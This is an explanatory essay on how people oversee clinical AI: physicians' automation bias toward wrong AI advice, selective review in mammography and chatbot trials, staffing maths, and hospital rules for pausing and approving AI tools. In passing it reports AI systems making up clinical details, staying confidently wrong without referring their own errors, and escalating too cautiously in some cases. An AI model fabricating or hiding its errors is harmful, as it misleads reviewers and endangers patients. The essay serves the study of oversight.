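People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and many would be horrified to learn that a stranger had read them. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the policy in force since July lets the company share conversations with the authorities without a warrant if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Defenders can reply that therapists also break confidentiality when a life is at risk, but therapists usually explain that exception at the first session, while few people read a chatbot's privacy policy. A short notice the first time someone brings up a sensitive subject would make the comparison fairer.

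Someone who expects the police to come may also decide to say nothing. OpenAI made a similar argument after Tumbler Ridge, saying that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. This objection is strongest for self-harm, because the person at risk decides whether to speak and can't be helped if they stay silent. It is weaker when someone threatens other people, because those people can't choose whether the user reveals the threat. OpenAI's published criteria for contacting the police mostly fit this distinction. They concern harm to others, although the company may also contact the police about a teenager in danger if it can't reach the parents.

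Trusted Contact is a good option for people who use it, because they choose who is alerted and receive a warning first. It does nothing for people too isolated to name anyone, and they may be the ones who most need a human to notice. With their permission, a chatbot could transfer the conversation directly to a crisis counsellor so that they don't have to start again.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. The user can dismiss an unneeded banner in a second. A wrong ban is worse but reversible. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 398,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the first half of 2026, of which the company upheld about 42,000. A family can't undo an armed police visit by filing an appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* raises the related question of how people can contest software's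 wrong estimate of their age. Someone reported to the police because of a chat has an even stronger claim to see and correct what the company sent.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't specified which figures the reports will contain. The most useful figures would be the number of flags at each step, the share that moderators upheld, how long moderators took to review them, and what happened to the people they reported.

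## Do professionals catch the errors of the AI they supervise?

Most of the limits described so far depend on someone, such as a physician in Utah or a dermatologist doing a second read, noticing when the AI is wrong. The earlier examples of when review is worthwhile use d = 0.5, meaning that reviewers correct half of the AI's errors, which may be too high.

A physician's signature on an AI-drafted prescription renewal adds little unless the physician can catch a bad one. That requires enough time to read the draft and some information besides the AI's own summary, because a summary that leaves out a fainting spell can look complete. The physician must also be able to judge the case without the AI's help, and be free to refuse the renewal without getting into trouble for slowing the queue.

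### Physicians who received wrong advice

Researchers can test reviewers by giving them advice they know is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 test of this kind in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

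Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors planted in three of six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. If these averages cover all six cases, the drop on the three with errors was probably about twice as large.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. An AI that was wrong half the time would also soon lose its users' trust. But in other ways, the trial made errors easier to catch. The physicians had about 12 minutes per case, far more than anyone clearing a queue of renewals, and much more reason to be suspicious than someone reviewing an AI that errs once in 200 cases.

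Experienced professionals catch more errors than novices do, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

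A warning at the right moment can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Planted errors are a favourable test of this method, because the other models are probably less likely to share them than mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself.

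Clinicians could also decide before they see the AI's answer. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more when the AI's recommendation came first. But in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps than those who saw it second. The AI in that trial was usually right, so deferring to it raised scores. The trial wasn't designed to test what happens when the AI is wrong.

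Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician's answer can influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI gave all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore hide each answer from the other party until both have answered.

### Can reviewers lose the skill they need?

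A reviewer who has used AI for years may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and turned it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it was installed with those in the three months after.

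In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This is a decline of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the decline.

Something other than lost skill might explain the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, and the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

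The results with the AI switched on also raise doubts, because doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%. That difference could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if heavier workloads or different patients had lowered detection in all examinations. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, so the extra missed growths were probably less dangerous ones.

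By contrast, the Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found that detection without the AI didn't decline, and that the doctors who were best at finding adenomas kept improving. It covered 4,712 matched patients at one centre over three years. But an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, acknowledges that the study team included developers of the software. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the AI as with it, and suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths.

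The evidence that AI erodes skill is suggestive at best, and it concerns people searching for growths, not people checking an AI's written decisions. A hospital can still test its own reviewers cheaply by hiding the AI's output on some cases every few months and comparing the reviewers' results with their earlier ones.

### When the clinician and AI do worse than the AI

In several studies, a human and an AI working together did worse than the AI alone, although human review is often defended on the grounds that the two together do better. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4, which didn't significantly improve their scores. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources.

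Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found a similar gap with a newer model. They had 101 American physicians write management plans for cases that generalists had referred to specialists. The physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but worse than leading models alone, often because they left out good recommendations the AI had given them. Adding all of its recommendations to their own plans would have raised their scores above the AI's.

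Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to show how this happens. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an answer with citations from an AI called CORA and let them change their minds. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Rearranging the published counts gives CORA's own accuracy, which was 87.5%, and the physicians' final answers:

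| | Physician ended up right | Physician ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right (644 answers) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA was wrong (92 answers) | 31 | 61 |

The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors, so d was about 34%. But they also rejected 67 of its 644 correct answers, so f, the rate of wrong overruling, was about 10%. In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it. By the earlier rule, and ignoring staff time, having these physicians overrule CORA would be worthwhile only if a typical CORA error did more than about twice as much harm as a wrong overruling.

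When physicians had the right answer and CORA didn't, they were less likely to keep their own if they thought a citation supported CORA. They kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no citation did. These numbers are small, and the citations weren't assigned at random, so the questions with persuasive citations may also have been harder.

Everett and colleagues had more success with the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. In their system, the clinician and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%, which wasn't significantly different from either group that used it.

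The AI's own accuracy was similar in both trials, and so were the clinicians' unaided scores. Results most likely improved because the newer system made clinicians confront disagreements, while those in the earlier trial could use an ordinary chatbot as they liked. Clinicians may also have become more used to AI between the trials.

To do better than the AI alone, people have to be right where it is wrong and know when to overrule it. Zöller and colleagues (2025) removed the need to decide when to overrule the AI by pooling answers that physicians and language models had given separately to 2,133 written cases. The pooled answers were the most accurate. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) emphasises a finding from the same study that helps explain this result, which is that the models' errors were more like each other's than like the physicians'.

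Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a tool. Clinicians and the AI separately diagnose the same cases, and the hospital counts how often both are wrong. In their example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases, the AI in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. The clinicians would therefore miss a fifth of the AI's errors even if its answers did not influence them. If the errors were independent, the clinicians would miss about a tenth. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count for a language model.

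Whether professionals catch an error also depends on its type. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI's responses. The cardiologists caught most of these fabrications, and those with the AI made fewer errors overall than those without it. One fabrication was a feature missing from the patient's heart scan report, which a cardiologist could check by reading the report. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

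Omissions are harder to catch than incorrect statements because the reviewer has to think of what isn't there. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations. A checklist of what a prescription renewal should contain, such as a recent kidney test, would probably help a reviewer more than an instruction to read carefully.

### Denials signed in seconds

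In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were signing denials in batches within seconds, without opening patients' files. Software called PxDx had flagged the claims because the treatment didn't match an accepted diagnosis.

A class action filed in California that July alleges that Cigna rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that state law required. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the lawsuit "baseless" and said only a small subset of services go through PxDx. In its answer to the court, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx may well be a simple matching program and not AI, but in either case a doctor who doesn't open the file can't catch its errors.

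Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025 but dismissed the claims for denied benefits. He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a filing by both sides, gives a trial date of 30 November 2027 and mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The California court had not yet ruled on whether the doctors' review was adequate.

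A large insurer might have been able to afford proper review. If a doctor spent three minutes on each of 200,000 denials, the work would take 10,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for five doctors. A law that requires a doctor's decision, as California's now does for denials based on medical necessity, needs some way to check that the doctor spent the time.

### Can a human check make a bad system look safe?

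In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight of these systems can do harm, because it relies on people to catch errors and research shows that they do this poorly. The human check then gives little protection but makes the system look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker takes the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

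Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to examine both. A hospital that followed this approach would have to plant some errors and report how many its physicians caught, rather than just promise that physicians will review every renewal.

The experiments mostly support Green's first premise, though reviewers caught most of the fabrications in the cardiology trial. His worry about false reassurance also applies to the FDA's exemption for decision support software, which doesn't require the clinician to check anything.

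Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. It gives patients someone who must answer for the decision and hear their appeal. It can also produce a record of failures. Utah was able to publish how often physicians disagreed with Doctronic's AI only because physicians had read the cases. Even Cigna's alleged rubber-stamping gives this argument some support, since the rule requiring individual examination gave patients grounds to sue. But on the current schedule, the trial would start more than four years after they filed.

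These benefits are real, but most don't depend on prior review. A hospital can give patients a quick appeal to someone who can reverse the decision, and log every reversal. Patients who never learn that the AI made a mistake wouldn't appeal, so the hospital would still need to check a sample of cases itself. Green seems right to demand evidence if the hospital claims that prior review also prevents harm.

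A reviewer who only has the authority to reject individual cases may see the same mistake every day and be unable to stop it. Amoei and colleagues want named people to be able to pause an AI tool, and would require a new audit after any safety signal or major update.

### Liability for errors a reviewer could hardly see

Suppose an AI interviews a patient and never asks about fainting. A physician reads the summary, sees nothing wrong and renews the patient's blood pressure tablets. A week later the patient faints and breaks a hip. In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to prove that the physician was less careful than a reasonable physician and that this caused the injury. If no reasonable reviewer could have spotted the problem, the physician should win.

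The defence is weaker than it sounds. The patient's lawyer can argue that a reasonable physician would have asked about fainting or opened the full record, and that by signing, the physician accepted the summary as sufficient. Jurors already know that the patient fell, so the missing question may seem more obvious to them than it did at the time. If the software's log shows that the physician spent four seconds on the case, it will look bad even if four minutes wouldn't have revealed the problem.

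Experiments like Qazi's could help the defence by showing that trained physicians often miss the same kind of error. They could also help the patient by showing that the risk of over-trusting AI was well known and that the physician should have guarded against it.

The physician is also easy to blame because their name is on the prescription. A developer can point to its terms of service or argue that its product only offered advice. A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the physicians it employs, and may be at fault itself if it expected them to clear 300 renewals an hour. But even if the hospital's insurer pays, a settlement on the physician's behalf goes into the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record that hospitals check when they hire. A physician who rejects the AI's advice also takes a risk, because the advice may be right.

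It would be fairer to hold reviewers responsible only for errors they could have found with the information and time they had. The deployer would be responsible for giving them too little of either, and the developer for faults in the software. The parties can divide the costs this way by contract, but that can't stop the patient from suing the physician. Physicians who agree to sign an AI's decisions should therefore ask for a written promise that the deployer will cover such claims, and for an hourly limit on the number of cases they have to review.

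## Can human review be confined to the cases that need it?

Physicians can more easily keep to an hourly limit on reviews if fewer cases need review. Under selective review, a score or rule determines which cases go to a human, and the rest get lighter review or none.

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 renewals and gets ten wrong. It also gives each case a risk score, and the clinic sends a physician the 200 cases (20%) that score above a set threshold. Eight of the errors are among those 200, and the other two are among the 800 cases that nobody reads, an error rate of 0.25%. If physicians correct half of the errors they see, they will correct four, compared with five if they had read all 1,000.

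A lower threshold for referral sends more cases to human review and misses fewer errors. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* shows this trade-off for 99,489 women in Norway who were screened for breast cancer. Screening found cancer in 688 of them. An AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the researchers worked out what would have happened if radiologists had not read the mammograms with low scores.

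| Mammograms left unread | Share of all mammograms | Cancers among them | Cancers per 10,000 unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–5 | 55% | 15 | 2.7 |
| Scores 1–7 | 71% | 21 | 3.0 |
| Scores 1–7, plus 8–9 in women with denser breasts | 77% | 33 | 4.3 |

Skipping mammograms with scores of 6 and 7, as well as those with scores of 1 to 5, would miss one more cancer for every 2,550 extra mammograms left unread. Also skipping those with scores of 8 and 9 in denser breasts would miss one more for every 514, which is a much worse trade-off.

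In several studies in the previous section, a human and an AI together did worse than the AI alone. Dividing the cases between them can work better. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a test on past mammograms in which software cleared the normal ones and helped radiologists with the rest. The combination caught 89.8% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average unaided radiologist and 84.6% for the software alone, and it raised fewer false alarms than either.

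### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested whether an AI score could be used to decide which mammograms need two readers. After each mammogram was taken, the hospital's imaging system randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI. The women and the staff who took the images didn't know which group the women were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

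The AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms expected at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could turn on marks around suspicious areas after looking at the images without them. Mammograms the software failed to score got the standard double reading. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading was finding only three cancers per 1,000 women, against the usual five.

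*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what screening found in the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results on interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
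|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. Only 7.2% scored 10, so radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings than in the control group, where two radiologists read every mammogram. They also found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives.

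The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, because it counts cancers that screening didn't catch. *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports that AI reduced these cancers by 12%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction. It was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

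MASAI doesn't show what removing the second reader does by itself. The AI group had the scores and marks as well as fewer readings, while the control group had no AI. The marks may have helped radiologists find enough extra cancers to make up for any that a second radiologist would have caught. A third group, with AI marks and two readers for everyone, would have separated these effects. The trial also used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

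A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the AI did not clear anyone alone there either. In Lång and colleagues' interim results, which cover the first 39,996 women in the AI group, the 7.2% with a score of 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with low scores, from 1 to 7. At the 50 mammograms an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, finding each of those six would take about 100 hours of reading.

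A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested a strategy in which AI cleared low-risk examinations by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. For comparison, radiologists also double-read every examination in the usual way. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, and so failed the trial's criterion for recalls.

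Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found. Many women might accept that. The extra recalls must have come from examinations that radiologists read with AI support, because women cleared by the AI were not recalled. The increase is therefore not a reason to have radiologists read low-risk examinations. A stronger reason for caution is that the trial's primary outcomes didn't include interval cancers.

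### AMIE and advice that waits for a physician

Selective review can also depend on what the AI is about to do. Google's AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version called g-AMIE, which takes the history by itself but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient.

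The chatbot asks about the problem, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow the list. Before each reply is sent, a separate program checks it for individual advice and can revise it up to three times. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician reviews every patient's case but doesn't have to be present for the interview.

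Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each run once with g-AMIE as the interviewer, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results. An AI rater scored the leading diagnoses in the second row below.

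| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text, though the consultation times came from an earlier study. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes.

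The reviewing physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. But their edits improved its diagnoses in only about four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that reviewers and raters may have had different ideas about what a note is for. Still, it is hard to argue from this study that a physician's approval made the diagnoses more accurate, though it did make a physician accountable for them.

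Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who had no training in text consultations. Physicians in particular are used to giving advice as they go. Actors also work from a script, while real patients may forget symptoms, contradict themselves or type very little.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) later tried AMIE with 100 real patients before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, worded as things to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every chat live and had to stop it if anyone was at risk of harm, the patient became very distressed, the AI might cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to end it. None had to be stopped. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90%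 of cases. Blinded raters judged its diagnoses and the safety of its plans similar to the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

These results are encouraging, but no stops in 100 chats is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. AMIE could also have made mistakes without a stop, because the supervising physician corrected any errors with the patient straight afterwards. The study left out pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. The clinicians received AMIE's transcript before the appointment, so their diagnoses weren't independent of it. Since a physician sat through every chat, the trial can't show whether reviewing cases later saves time with real patients.

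### Errors that don't refer themselves

The main weakness of selective review is that an AI can be confidently wrong. If it gives a dangerous case a low risk score, nobody reviews the case.

*Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* found seven cancers, about a tenth of the total, among mammograms that the AI scored 5 or less. A panel of radiologists judged all but one clearly visible, and three were 20 mm across. Leaving only mammograms with scores of 1 and 2 unread would have missed no cancers, but it would have reduced the number to read by 19% instead of 53%.

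A better model doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The update improved at flagging cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not those they had missed. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, in which case no score could have flagged them all. An update can also shift the scores, so the old threshold may refer too many cases or too few.

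Language models are harder to check because fluent text can hide their errors. One of g-AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then listed the absence of such pain as a reason an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. That reasoning follows from the note, so a confidence score based on the note might well be high.

A hospital that uses a model's confidence to decide which cases to refer needs to know whether that confidence is lower when the model is wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that reports 90% confidence in every case and is right in 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the hospital choose which cases to refer. Ye and colleagues describe a more useful test, the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of cases the model answers by itself. The Norwegian table above gives three points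 on such a curve.

Published evidence of this kind for medical language models is thin. Ye and colleagues point out that medical benchmarks rarely test calibration. In Utah's pilot, physicians found Doctronic's AI too cautious in some cases it escalated and possibly not cautious enough in some renewals it recommended. The highest level of autonomy defined by Zhu and colleagues relies on the AI to call a human for exceptions, and they concluded in July 2026 that no current system fully reaches it.

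g-AMIE avoids the problem by deferring all individual advice, however confident it is. But even this rule has a blurred edge. When three raters labelled individual advice in earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed only 80% of the time.

An AI can't be relied on to refer its own confident errors, so some cases need to reach a human by another route. Fixed rules are the simplest route, though they only work for dangers that someone has foreseen. Vedadi and colleagues explain that Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, excludes high-risk conversations. A prescription renewal service could send every request for a blood thinner to a physician, even if the AI rates the case as safe.

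Patients can also flag cases that need human review, sometimes with information the AI didn't have. In MASAI's interim results, 114 of the 440 women recalled with scores of 1 to 9 were recalled because they had reported a symptom, such as a lump, compared with only 11 of the 416 recalled with a score of 10. Any system that talks to patients should let them ask for a person at any point. But patients who feel well, or who find the AI's answer convincing, have no reason to ask.

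Random checks of unreferred cases can reveal common errors that neither rules nor patients pick up, but they easily miss rare ones. If radiologists had rechecked a random tenth of the 30,464 low-scoring mammograms in MASAI, they would have had a 53% chance of seeing none of the six cancers. Following patients through a cancer registry, as MASAI did, finds far more but takes years. Hospitals that add a second read to DERM, the skin cancer software, check everyone it would discharge. This avoids missing rare errors through sampling but gives up much of the saving.

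### How many reviewers does it take?

The number of reviewers a clinic needs is:

**cases per day × share referred × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer has per day**

Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 cases a day, each reviewer has six hours a day for reviews, and the average review takes five minutes. Reviewing every case would take 5,000 minutes a day and require 14 reviewers. If the AI refers 20% of cases and only those are reviewed, the work would take 1,000 minutes and require three reviewers.

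Three reviewers would probably be too few, because the AI refers the hard cases. If those take ten minutes each, the 200 referred cases need 2,000 minutes. The other 800 would then average 3.75 minutes each, so checking a random 5% of them adds 150 minutes. The clinic would need six reviewers, with ten minutes to spare between them. Referring a fifth of the cases therefore cuts the staff by a little over half rather than by four-fifths.

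Six reviewers would also fall behind if a flu outbreak raised the referral rate to 30%. About 97 referred cases would still be waiting at closing time. The clinic should decide in advance which cases can wait until morning and who will come in to review the rest. Raising the threshold to clear the queue would leave more errors unreviewed on the days when patients are sickest.

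## How are limits on autonomy recorded, reviewed and changed?

When a clinic raises its referral threshold on a busy afternoon, it changes what its AI may do alone. If nobody records the old threshold, who changed it and why, the new one may still be in use months later, and nobody will know whether the evidence for the system still applies.

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from September 2025, is the nearest thing to a common American standard for managing such decisions. It was published by the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together clinicians and companies. Under the guidance, each hospital should set up a formal structure for overseeing AI, choose someone with technical expertise to lead it and keep the governing board informed. Hospitals should also check a tool more often the closer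 it is to decisions about patients. The guidance doesn't define levels of autonomy or specify which decisions a clinician must approve, so each hospital has to decide these itself.

### From request to approval

Suppose a primary care clinic wants an AI system to answer messages patients send through its website. Most are about appointments or existing treatment, but a few describe chest pain.

At Mount Sinai, a group of New York hospitals, the person sponsoring the system would have to take it to an AI Review Board before anyone bought or used it. Under the *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025), the board approves a tool for one intended use, and each other use needs separate approval. Permission to answer questions about appointments therefore wouldn't extend to questions about side effects. But the policy defines an AI tool as software that "can independently change its own analytical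 methods". Many medical AI products change only when the developer updates them, so read literally, the policy wouldn't require approval for them, which can't be what Mount Sinai intended.

UW Medicine, a Seattle hospital group, avoids this problem in its policy *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Healthcare Setting* (2025), which lists 13 features, each of which normally triggers an internal review. They include output that patients see, an unknown error rate, and automation of clinical care "with or without human validation". Because of that last phrase, a department can't skip the review by promising that a nurse will check everything.

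Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* lets the committee assess a new model by having it run in the background for six months before deciding whether clinicians may use it. The message system would draft replies that nobody sent, and staff would compare them with what the clinicians wrote. The comparison would be blinded, since the clinicians wouldn't have seen the AI's drafts, and would add little cost. Approval requires a unanimous vote, with at least six of the nine voting departments present.

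The people who assess a system should preferably not be the people who asked for it. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University, describes a deployment team that includes one person who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology. A separate team oversees them, with no members in common if possible. Mount Sinai is less strict about this after approval. The sponsor and the department's leader review the tool's performance themselves and report to the committee, although they have an obvious reason to conclude that it works.

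Hospitals differ in whose approval they require. *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (Kansas Health Institute, 2026) requires signatures for a high-risk tool from a clinical lead, IT or security, compliance or privacy, and a final approving authority. In a small hospital one person may hold several of these roles, so four signatures could represent one opinion. At Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals in England, the chief finance officer sponsors the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Underwood and Beech, 2026), and an information governance and cyber group approved it. That group is well placed to judge whether a messaging system keeps patients' details private, but clinicians need to judge whether its replies about chest pain are safe.

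Stopping a system has to be much quicker than approving it. A Mount Sinai committee may suspend a tool while it investigates a concern, but a committee is little help at two o'clock on a Sunday morning. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter in a handbook for university hospitals, recommends specifying four things in advance:

- what makes the system pause automatically
- who may pause and restart it
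- how staff do the work in the meantime
- how often they test the switch

A rehearsal might show that the backup plan depends on someone who doesn't work nights. Another chapter, *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, proposes letting the hospital's AI committee end a project without the department's agreement.

It makes sense to let any nurse on duty pause the message system but only the committee restart it. An unnecessary pause wastes a few hours of staff time, while leaving a faulty system on could lead to a patient's death.

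### What a usable record contains

Joyce and colleagues want every hospital to keep a searchable inventory of its clinical AI tools, listing each tool's purpose, intended users, conditions of use and accountable person. The inventory would identify who is responsible for a tool, but a nurse may not be able to tell from it whether the AI was allowed to answer a particular message. It would also need to list the exclusions, the permitted actions and the form of review. Utah's prescribing agreements are among the few public records of this kind, though Doctronic's agreement, as signed, has no pass marks.

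The specimen below is for an imaginary clinic that receives 2,000 messages a week. All of its figures are illustrative.

| Entry | Message system |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer messages that patients send through the clinic's website |
| Exclusions | Test results, new symptoms, mental health and changes of medicine, which staff answer themselves |
| Patients | Registered adults who write in English, except those who are pregnant or left hospital in the past 30 days |
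| Version | Model 4.1 with instruction set 12, unchanged since 1 May 2026 |
| Permitted actions | Send replies about appointments, forms and opening hours; draft replies about existing treatment; pass any message to a nurse. Its login can't change medical records or place orders |
| Review | A nurse approves every treatment reply before it goes out, and reads a random 150 of the other replies each month |
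| Escalation triggers | Any excluded subject or patient, signs of an emergency, a request for a person, or a second message about the same problem within a day. Urgent cases reach the on-call nurse within 15 minutes, and the patient sees emergency numbers at once |
| Pass marks | No clinical question answered without a nurse in 300 reviewed replies; all 300 test emergencies escalated |
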